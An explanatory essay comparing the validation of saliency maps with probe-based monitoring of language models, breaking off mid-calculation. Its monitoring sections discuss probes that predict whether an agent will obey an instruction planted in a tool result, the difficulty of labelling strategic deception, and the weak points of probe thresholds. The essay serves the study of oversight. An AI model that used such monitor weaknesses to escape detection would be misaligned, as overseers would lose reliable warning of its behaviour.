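# What the validation history of saliency maps implies for probe-based AI auditing

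## What saliency maps and probes claim to show

A saliency map scores each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a network and predicts a label from them, such as "dangerous request" or "harmless request". People use both to learn why a network produces an output, or what it is about to produce, without relying on the output alone. Saliency maps spread through machine learning in the 2010s, but it was not until 2018 that randomization tests showed that some popular ones barely depended on the network. AI developers have since begun to audit and monitor language models with probes. Whether the problems with saliency maps are a warning for probes depends on what each tool can establish.

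### Weights, gradients and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class of object. A language model turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. Training sets the weights. A language model in training receives the opening of a passage and produces its probabilities, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The algorithm repeats this over a huge body of text.

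The training algorithm uses a gradient to determine which way to shift each weight. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each number that could be changed, and each derivative measures how fast the result changes with that number. Training uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. Many saliency maps start instead from the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, with the weights held fixed.

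The network computes in layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The vector of numbers at a given layer for a given input is called the activation. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A language model has one activation vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for every token at every layer.

### The gradient map of a two-weight model

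*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) treats an explanation as a function that takes an input of *d* numbers and returns *d* scores, one for each number. In the simplest case, the gradient map, each score is the derivative of the model's output with respect to that input number. The paper illustrates this with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are w₁ and w₂, so the gradient map is (w₁, w₂).

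If the weights are 3 and −1, the map is (3, −1). Raising x₁ by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by one unit lowers it by 1. Changing the weights changes the map, as it should if the map explains this particular model. A linear model has the same map for every input, but a deep network's map varies because each derivative describes the network's behaviour only near a given input.

Even with only two known weights, "how much did each input matter?" has more than one reasonable answer. Take the input (1, 5), for which the output is 3 − 5 = −2. The gradient map ranks x₁ first. Another common method multiplies each derivative by the input value, which gives (3, −5) and ranks x₂ first. A perturbation method, which alters parts of the input and records the effect, might set each number to zero in turn, which changes the output by 3 for x₁ and by 5 for x₂. All three calculations are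 correct. The gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in each input, while the other two describe how much each input contributes to the current output.

### A probe in two dimensions

To build a probe, a researcher collects labeled texts, runs them through a trained model, stores the activations at some layer and fits a classifier to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for Google's language model. In a linear probe, the classifier multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, averages over the text's tokens and adds a constant. The probe raises an alarm if the resulting score exceeds a threshold.

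Herrmann and Levinstein explain probes by pretending that activations have two dimensions instead of thousands, which also makes a numerical example easy to follow. Suppose two dangerous requests produce the activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (2, 4). A probe with weights 1 and −1 and no constant subtracts the second number from the first, so both dangerous requests score 2 and both harmless ones score −2. With the threshold at zero, the boundary is the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. A new request at (5, 2) scores 3, so it falls on the dangerous side. Raising the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope.

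Researchers find probe weights in several ways. Kramár and colleagues minimize the error of the probe's predictions on the training labels. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses a shortcut, averaging the activations for correct answers and for incorrect answers, then subtracting one average from the other. In the example, this gives (3.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 3.5) = (2, −2), the same direction as before. With thousands of dimensions, the line becomes a higher-dimensional flat surface, but the arithmetic stays the same.

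The probe's formula looks just like the linear model in the saliency example. In that example the weights belonged to the model under study, but the probe's weights were fitted afterwards, to labels someone chose, without changing the model. The fitting finds a direction along which the two groups of activations differ, but the model may not use that direction.

### Held-out data, error rates and AUROC

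A classifier can do well on its training examples without learning anything general. Adebayo and colleagues trained image networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the training set. The same networks did no better than guessing on new images, which means about 10% accuracy for the ten handwritten digits. Probes can memorize too. A straight line in two dimensions can separate any three points that are not on one line, however they are labeled, and a linear probe in 4,000 dimensions can in general do the same for 4,001 examples. Accuracy therefore counts only when measured on held-out data, meaning examples not used in fitting. Kramár and colleagues also choose the threshold on a validation set that shares no prompts with either the training set or the test set.

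Two rates describe a probe's performance at a given threshold. Suppose the held-out data contain 100 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the probe raises an alarm on 80 of the dangerous requests and 50 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. At these rates, if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a million requests will produce 800 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms will be correct.

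Researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on a threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. Let three dangerous requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs, the dangerous request has the higher score in ten, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Yet an operator who can tolerate no false alarm on these requests must set the threshold at 0.7, and will catch one dangerous request out of three.

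Gao found the same gap on a larger scale. A probe had to predict whether a software agent would carry out an attacker's instruction planted in a tool result it had just received. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases, each consisting of ten attempts at the same task, and set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went wrong. Part of the gap comes from switching from attempts to cases, but a reviewer would have to deal with cases.

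### Three claims that a score can support

An alarm from a probe can mean that the input has some property (this request is dangerous), that the model is in some state (it represents its own answer as false), or that the model will do something (it will follow the planted instruction). The activations may be identical in all three cases, since only the labels differ. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes an example with two probes on the same multiple-choice questions. One predicts the option the model will select, and the other predicts the correct option. Their labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong, so if the model answered every question correctly, no accuracy figure could tell the probes apart.

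Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because people can read the input and label it. Testing them requires held-out examples that vary widely, including harmless ones with dangerous-sounding words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes for harmful requests that flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Testing also requires a comparison with a black-box baseline, which here is a detector that uses only the text. As Gao points out, the model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold information about the label that the text lacks. A probe can still be more convenient, because the information may be easier to extract from the activations and the model has already done most of the computing.

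A claim about the model's state needs more evidence than a probe's accurate predictions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the formation of a representation (a feature can be decoded from the activations) from its use (the model's later computation depends on it). A probe alone provides evidence only about formation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a powerful probe may itself compute the property from surface patterns in the activations, in which case even formation is in doubt.

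Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a model to count as representing something as true. The decoded values should be accurate on questions where the model very probably has the facts right. They should be coherent, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values. The same decoding should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. And the model should use the representation in producing its output, which researchers can test by intervening. In one example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. A model can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and the last is the hardest to test because nobody fully understands how a language model's representations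 lead to its output.

Probe accuracy alone has already misled people. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones very well on their own data, which contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

For a probe meant to predict future behaviour, the researcher stores the activation before the model acts and uses what the model does next as the label. The predictions must hold up on new tasks and improve on what an observer could predict from the visible history, but nobody has to understand the model's state. A probe can detect a state without predicting behaviour. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect corrupted context in chains of arithmetic.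 The probes detected it almost perfectly but gave no information about whether the final answer would be correct.

### Who has the right answer?

The basic difference between the two tools is that probes have labels, whereas nobody has a correct saliency map to compare a new one with. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the correct map depends on the model as well as the image, and a person can't tell which cues the model relied on by looking at the image. If someone already had the true explanation, they wouldn't need a method to produce it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, link the long-standing difficulty of comparing saliency methods to this lack of a correct map.

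Researchers score saliency maps by how well they fall inside a box that a person has drawn around an object, such as a boat in a photograph. The box marks where the boat is, which may not be what the network uses to recognize it. If the network relies on the surrounding water, a faithful map will highlight the water and score poorly, a problem that *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) acknowledges in its own evaluation. A strange-looking map may come from a bad method or a bad network, and we can't tell which from the map alone. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) addresses this by constructing artificial tasks in which the experimenter controls what the model relies on, though these tasks are simpler than the problems people care about.

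One can at least count a probe's errors. The weakness is instead in the labels, which may be labels for the wrong property. Herrmann and Levinstein note that any usable set of true statements has to consist of settled facts, and for settled facts "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". A probe that detected either of those properties would score the same as one that detected truth.

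Deception is harder still. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but this looks more like a conditioned reflex than a plan to mislead her. When a model is told to play a dishonest character, it is unclear whether it is deceiving anyone or following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model represents as true, so an apparent lie may be sincere.

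Having labels is a large advantage when probing for dangerous requests, which people can read, and for future actions, which they can wait to see. The advantage is much smaller for the model's internal states, because the label is itself an inference about the inside of the network. A probe for such a state is therefore nearly as hard to validate as a saliency map.

### Audits and monitoring

When people use the probe also matters. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish between auditing a model for concerning behaviour before deployment, monitoring its activity in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. Before release, an auditor can treat a high score as a lead, then read the transcript, vary the prompt and look for other evidence to reach a judgement about the model.

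Monitoring produces a decision on each request or action, often with nobody watching. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), it can prevent harm by detecting concerning behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Google uses probes this way to detect cyber-attack requests to Gemini. Conditions also change after release, and NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists drift and unforeseen outputs among its reasons for measuring systems in use. Demand for probes in this role is also growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on monitoring activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

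For an alarm that runs all the time, the false positive rate at one fixed threshold matters far more than the AUROC, and false alarms accumulate. Gao calculates that if a probe has a 5% false positive rate on each step and an agent takes ten independent steps, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. To set a threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 5% with 95% confidence, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. With fewer, there is more than a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the highest-scoring 5% of such cases. In one of Gao's experiments, on an agent operating business software through a browser, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, but only 23 such cases were available, so Gao's procedure set no threshold.

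## 2009 to 2017: How saliency maps were built and why they were adopted

The inventors of saliency methods had no correct map to compare theirs with, so they had to find other evidence that their methods worked. Some checked their maps against established chemistry or the positions of objects in photographs. Others relied on mathematical axioms or volunteers, and quite a few mainly judged the maps by eye. They usually wanted to fix a particular fault in an earlier method.

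### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, wanted to know which features of one particular input had led a classifier to its answer. The usual tools ranked features by their importance across a whole dataset, and by the team's account only decision trees could explain single cases. They proposed the gradient. If p(x) is the model's probability that x belongs to the positive class, the explanation for an input x₀ is

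∇p(x₀) = (∂p/∂x₁, …, ∂p/∂x_d), evaluated at x = x₀.

For their main test, they trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures were harmful and five were protective. The team ranked all 142 by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten harmful ones ranked near the top, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The tenth harmful one occurred in very few compounds, so the model had little chance to learn about it. The gradients also reproduced a known exception. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids, where the epoxide gradients were close to zero.

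A faulty method is unlikely to match independent knowledge in such detail. But this check works only where that knowledge exists and the model has learned it.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to image networks. They took the derivative of the network's score S_c for class c with respect to every colour value in the image I, and kept the largest absolute value at each pixel:

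M(i, j) = max over colours k of |∂S_c/∂I(i, j, k)|.

Taking absolute values throws away the sign, so the map shows that a pixel matters but not whether it counts for or against the class.

Simonyan and colleagues offered example pictures and an entry in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, in which programs had to draw boxes around objects. A segmentation program took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the least salient 30% as background, then outlined the object. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4% without training on boxes. The winner, which had trained on boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%, but the team's own entry from the year before had also trained on them and had an error rate of 50.0%. The gradient therefore tends to be large on the object, which is useful for finding objects, but the network may still have relied on the background.

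### Occlusion and the DeconvNet

Image networks of this period were mostly convolutional, meaning each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. Many also used ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that without insight into a network's layers, designing better networks was trial and error. Their DeconvNet runs the network's operations backwards. The user picks one activation and sets the others in its layer to zero. The program then returns each value to the position of the pooling maximum, applies a ReLU, applies the filters in transposed form, and repeats these steps layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The resulting picture shows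 the pattern that triggered the chosen activation. These pictures exposed faults in the first two layers of a leading network, and its accuracy improved after Zeiler and Fergus shrank its first filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and halved the step between filter positions.

The same paper introduced occlusion, the simplest perturbation method. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced that probability, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

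They also used occlusion to check the DeconvNet. When the square covered the region shown in a DeconvNet picture, activity in the corresponding part of the network fell sharply. This is better evidence than how a picture looks, because it comes from changing the input and measuring the effect on the network. But they showed it for only three images, and grey squares were rare in the network's training data. In one of the three, what the network detected differed from what it used to classify the image: the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

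### Guided Backpropagation and the appeal of sharp pictures

The DeconvNet needs the recorded positions of the pooling maxima. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without pooling, and for its higher layers the DeconvNet failed to produce recognizable images. Their remedy, Guided Backpropagation, changes one rule. Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that the DeconvNet and the plain gradient differ only in how they treat a ReLU on the way back. The plain gradient blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. The DeconvNet ignores that input and blocks any signal that is itself negative. Guided Backpropagation does both:

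| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues dropped negative signals because they come from neurons that lower the activation the user wants to see. The only evidence they gave for the method was its strikingly sharp pictures. They acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient. The scores therefore no longer measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that the method cannot show which parts of an image count against a class.

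Any program that traces edges will produce sharp pictures without using a network, so sharpness alone doesn't show that a saliency map reflects the network. Guided Backpropagation was later among the methods that failed the randomization tests.

### Dividing up the score, and deleting pixels

A derivative does not measure how much each pixel contributes to the current score. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to divide the score itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output f(x) and passes it back so that the relevance in every layer adds up to f(x). In the basic rule, neuron k hands its relevance R_k to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

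R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk,

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ik the weight that connects it to k. Suppose a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 4 and −1, which total 3. It hands back 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, and these again add up to 6. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the scores explode, so one practical version adds a small constant and gives up exact conservation.

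Bach and colleagues showed that conservation alone guarantees little by giving a rule that satisfies it but assigns every pixel the same sign. They therefore tested their maps on handwritten digits by switching pixels between black and white. Switching the highest-scoring pixels first made the network's prediction for the correct digit fall quickly, while switching pixels with scores near zero had little effect. Some of the highest scores were on blank areas. For example, the gap on the left of a 3 is evidence that it is not an 8, and filling it in changed the network's answer to 8. For this reason, they rejected object outlines as a standard for judging maps. They also considered whether LRP was merely an edge detector, and showed a photograph of a lamp in front of busy wallpaper whose many edges received low scores. This was the right concern, but they checked it on only a handful of photographs.

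Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned pixel inversion into a general test. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by saliency and replaced them one after another with random colours, up to the first 100, or 15.7% of the image. Their measure is the average drop in the class score along the way:

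AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)⟩, summed over k = 0, …, L,

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. If the score goes from 10 to 7, 5 and 4, the AOPC is (0 + 3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5. A worse ranking that takes it to 9, 8 and 8 scores 1.25.

On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP ranked first, the DeconvNet second and the plain gradient last. On one collection, the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking. Most of the team had also worked on LRP, but they argued that the test does not favour it, since the procedure does not depend on conservation.

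Deletion does test a map against the network's behaviour, but an image with patches of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so, as Wang and colleagues note, the score may fall because of the noise as well as the missing information. Random rankings are also easy to beat. Objects and edges usually matter to image classifiers, so a program that marked them without using the network would probably do better than chance. Samek and colleagues also compared the maps' file sizes and counted smaller files as better, which favours tidy maps whether or not they are right.

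They wrote in passing that "a random classifier will provide random heatmaps", but did not test this. The closest they came was a small experiment in which the AOPC rose with a network's accuracy during training. But the AOPC depends on the network's scores as well as on the map, so it could have risen even if the maps had stayed the same.

### LIME, Grad-CAM and tests on people

LRP and the gradient need access to the inside of a network. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method meant to explain any classifier in units that people can read. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a text with some words removed, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to the predictions and uses the coefficients as the scores. Because the copies are a sample, another run can give different scores. *Why Should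 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

One LIME example shows why people wanted explanations. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME revealed that it was exploiting a quirk of the dataset, which *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) remarks would have been hard to see from the accuracy or the raw data. Another classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people used the explanations to choose between models and to improve a bad one. These experiments tested usefulness, which is what most users care about. But an obvious fault like the snow is easy to recognize once a map highlights it, and only later trials tested how well people handle faults they don't already suspect.

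Class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, worked only on networks with a particular kind of pooling layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) removed that restriction with gradients. Let A_k be the grid of activations that filter k produces in the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over the grid to get a weight ω_k for each filter, and then adds up the grids:

map = ReLU(Σ_k ω_k A_k), with ω_k = average over positions of ∂f_c/∂A_k.

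The grid is much coarser than the image, so the map is blurry. The team combined the map with Guided Backpropagation to add fine detail and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

In their studies, people without training could tell a stronger network from a weaker one by looking at the maps. A shorter paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that they could do so even when the two networks made identical predictions. The maps must therefore have contained some information about the networks, but they may not have shown the networks' reasons. People may prefer the network with the more sensible-looking map, and a weak network can produce one.

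### A warning in 2016

In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, examined what the backward methods respond to by comparing the DeconvNet, the plain gradient and a hybrid similar to Guided Backpropagation. In all three, the picture depends on the neuron the user chooses to explain and on information recorded during the forward pass (the pooling positions and, except in the DeconvNet, which ReLUs were on). Mahendran and Vedaldi held the recorded information fixed and changed the neuron, trying the most active one, a random one and a random mixture of all the neurons. For the deeper layers, the pictures barely changed.

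The plain gradient and the hybrid picked out whatever prominent object the network had detected, almost regardless of which class was asked about, while the DeconvNet's response was nearly uniform. This undermined the usual reading of such maps, because a user who asks for the evidence for "dog" and then for "cat" expects two different answers.

They then used the maps to outline objects in 4,276 photographs, with the help of a segmentation program. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. With one standard network, the plain gradient reached 57%, the hybrid 56% and the DeconvNet 48%. As a baseline, they gave the segmentation program the same blob for every photograph, which reached 46%. So the DeconvNet, whose pictures had impressed people for three years, was hardly better at finding objects than a blob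 that depended on neither the network nor the photograph. The hybrid's much sharper pictures brought no gain over the plain gradient. The plain gradient clearly beat the blob, yet its maps contained very little information about the chosen class. A method can therefore pass a localization test and still fail to explain the network's decision.

One of their illustrations used random filter weights to show that the extent of the highlighted region came from the network's architecture, not from training. They did not develop this into a test of the methods.

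### Axioms: Integrated Gradients and SHAP

The gradient has another weakness, which Baehrens and colleagues had already pointed out: it can be zero where a feature plainly matters. Take a model with one input, f(x) = min(x, 1), at x = 2. Raising x from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The formula for Integrated Gradients is

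IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which accounts for the whole change in the output.

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ the derivatives are constant, so the integral is simply w_i and

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · w_i.

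With the earlier weights of 3 and −1 and the input (1, 5), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and −5. They add up to −2, the difference between f(x) = −2 and f(x′) = 0. A baseline of (1, 1) gives scores of 0 and −4, so the first input appears not to matter, because it equals its baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still called the choice of baseline an open research question. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps along the line.

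The evidence for Integrated Gradients was mainly axiomatic. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero score. According to *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), earlier gradient methods were designed without this requirement. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, and LRP was designed without this requirement. The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline.

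The inventors of Integrated Gradients presented axioms as a way to rule out methods with definite faults. Axioms can do that, but they don't identify a correct map. The original paper argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to this claim, and proves uniqueness under different sets of axioms.

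The axioms also don't require very different networks to have visibly different maps. Implementation invariance applies only to equal networks, which must have equal maps, and completeness fixes only the total of the scores. In the linear formula, every score contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so with a black baseline any black pixel in the image scores zero whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, every linear model's map is therefore confined to the shape of the digit, even if the model's weights are random.

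In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) raised a different problem, that it was unclear how the many existing methods were related or when to prefer one to another. Their framework, SHAP, treats features as players in a game who share a payout, which is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. A feature's share, called its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. Suppose the average prediction is 0.2, and the prediction is 0.5 when only feature A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are known. A adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its share is 0.45. B adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.7, the difference between the prediction of 0.9 and the average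 of 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, belong to one class, and that only one solution in this class has a set of desirable properties. Each additional feature doubles the number of feature combinations, so calculating this solution exactly soon becomes impractical. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that the general-purpose approximation assumes that features are independent and the model is linear. The uniqueness proof applies to the exact values and doesn't establish how closely the software approximates them.

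### SmoothGrad and learned masks

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

M can be any gradient method. The team tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, judged the results by their "visual coherence", and put maps of more than 200 images online. A smoother map is easier to read, but if the network's output really does change abruptly from one pixel to the next, the speckle is accurate.

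*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), by Fong and Vedaldi, objected that most existing pictures were intuitive but had no clear meaning. Occlusion has a clear meaning, but someone has to choose the size and shape of the square. Fong and Vedaldi let an optimization algorithm find the region instead. It searches for a mask m, with a value of 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where it is deleted. For one class, leaving out a refinement that shifts the image slightly, it minimizes

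λ₁ · (amount deleted) + λ₂ · (roughness of the mask) + f_c(masked image).

The result is a small, smooth region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. Anyone can check this by removing the region and running the network again. The result still depends on λ₁ and λ₂, and on what replaces the deleted pixels. Fong and Vedaldi also validated the method with localization and a "pointing game", which counts how often a map's highest point falls on the object. Both have the limits of all localization tests.

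### Why people adopted the maps

Saliency maps were very easy to make, and they didn't require anyone to retrain a model or accept lower accuracy. Simonyan and colleagues needed a single backward pass and no labels beyond those used to train the network. Training also relies on gradients, so any toolbox for convolutional networks already contained the necessary code, as Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote. Integrated Gradients takes a few calls to the same gradient function. Bach and colleagues ran LRP on a pre-trained network they had downloaded.

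Free software removed most of the remaining work of applying saliency methods. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) provided one package. The Grad-CAM team released its code with an online demonstration, and SHAP came as a Python toolset. By 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a Google Scholar search for "explainable AI" returned more than 200,000 results.

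Demand also came from outside the field. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, to apply from May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have an individual decision explained, but organizations that expected such a right had a reason to look for explanation methods that worked on their existing models.

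Saliency maps appealed to people in medicine because an expert could use them to check a classification. Bach and colleagues had proposed that heatmaps would allow this and also direct experts' attention to suspicious regions. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied LRP to classifiers of tissue images, and *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes its use for brain and body scans. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) counts SHAP among the most widely used explanation methods, especially in biology and medicine.

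## 2017 to 2018: Randomization tests show that some maps ignore the model

In 2015, Samek and colleagues assumed that a random classifier would produce random heatmaps. The first systematic test, in 2018, showed that this is false for some popular methods. The test takes little compute. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. In 2017, another group had found the opposite fault, in which maps changed even though the network behaved exactly as before.

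### Maps that change when the model does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that make the same predictions from differently encoded images. The second network receives every image x with a constant vector m added to it. A neuron in its first layer multiplies the pixels by its weights w and adds a constant b₂, called the bias. If b₂ = b₁ − w·m, then

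w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁,

which is what the same neuron computes in the first network. Everything after the first layer is therefore identical, and so is the gradient.

The earlier linear model f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ shows how shifting the inputs can change a saliency map even when the output stays the same. For the input (1, 5), the output is −2, and multiplying each derivative by its input gives (3, −5). If we subtract 1 from both inputs and add 2 to the model to compensate, the input becomes (0, 4) and the output is still −2. But gradient-times-input now gives (0, −4), so the first input seems to no longer matter.

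Kindermans and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient-times-input and LRP did not. Integrated Gradients also gave the same maps when its baseline was the darkest value in the data, but not when the baseline was all zeros, because zero is black in one encoding and white in the other.

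Kindermans and colleagues also computed an added vector that would make gradient-times-input display a hand-drawn cat, and limited the vector so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient-times-input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline then showed the cat as the explanation for a digit. A manipulated map would be much harder to spot if the input were an audio recording.

These methods are defensible if users know which starting point they have chosen, because a contribution is always relative to some starting point and a new encoding changes what is being measured. But many users just run the software with its default settings. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) reports a more general instability, in which two similar images with the same prediction can have very different maps.

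### Why Guided Backpropagation returns the image

Guided Backpropagation passed the shift test, but Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found that similar methods produce nearly the same picture whichever neuron the user selects. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, with all weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that as the number of filters grows, the Guided Backpropagation map for every class approaches the input image, apart from overall brightness.

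A patch of two pixels with the values (2, 1) is enough to see how this happens. Let there be eight filters, pointing in evenly spaced directions around a circle. The ReLU stays on only for filters with a positive response to the patch, here (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). All four point roughly the same way as the patch. On the way back, each filter is multiplied by a signal from the output layer, and in a random network these signals are random too. Suppose they are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The plain gradient adds up to

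(1, 0) − (0.7, 0.7) + (0, 1) − (0.7, −0.7) = (−0.4, 1),

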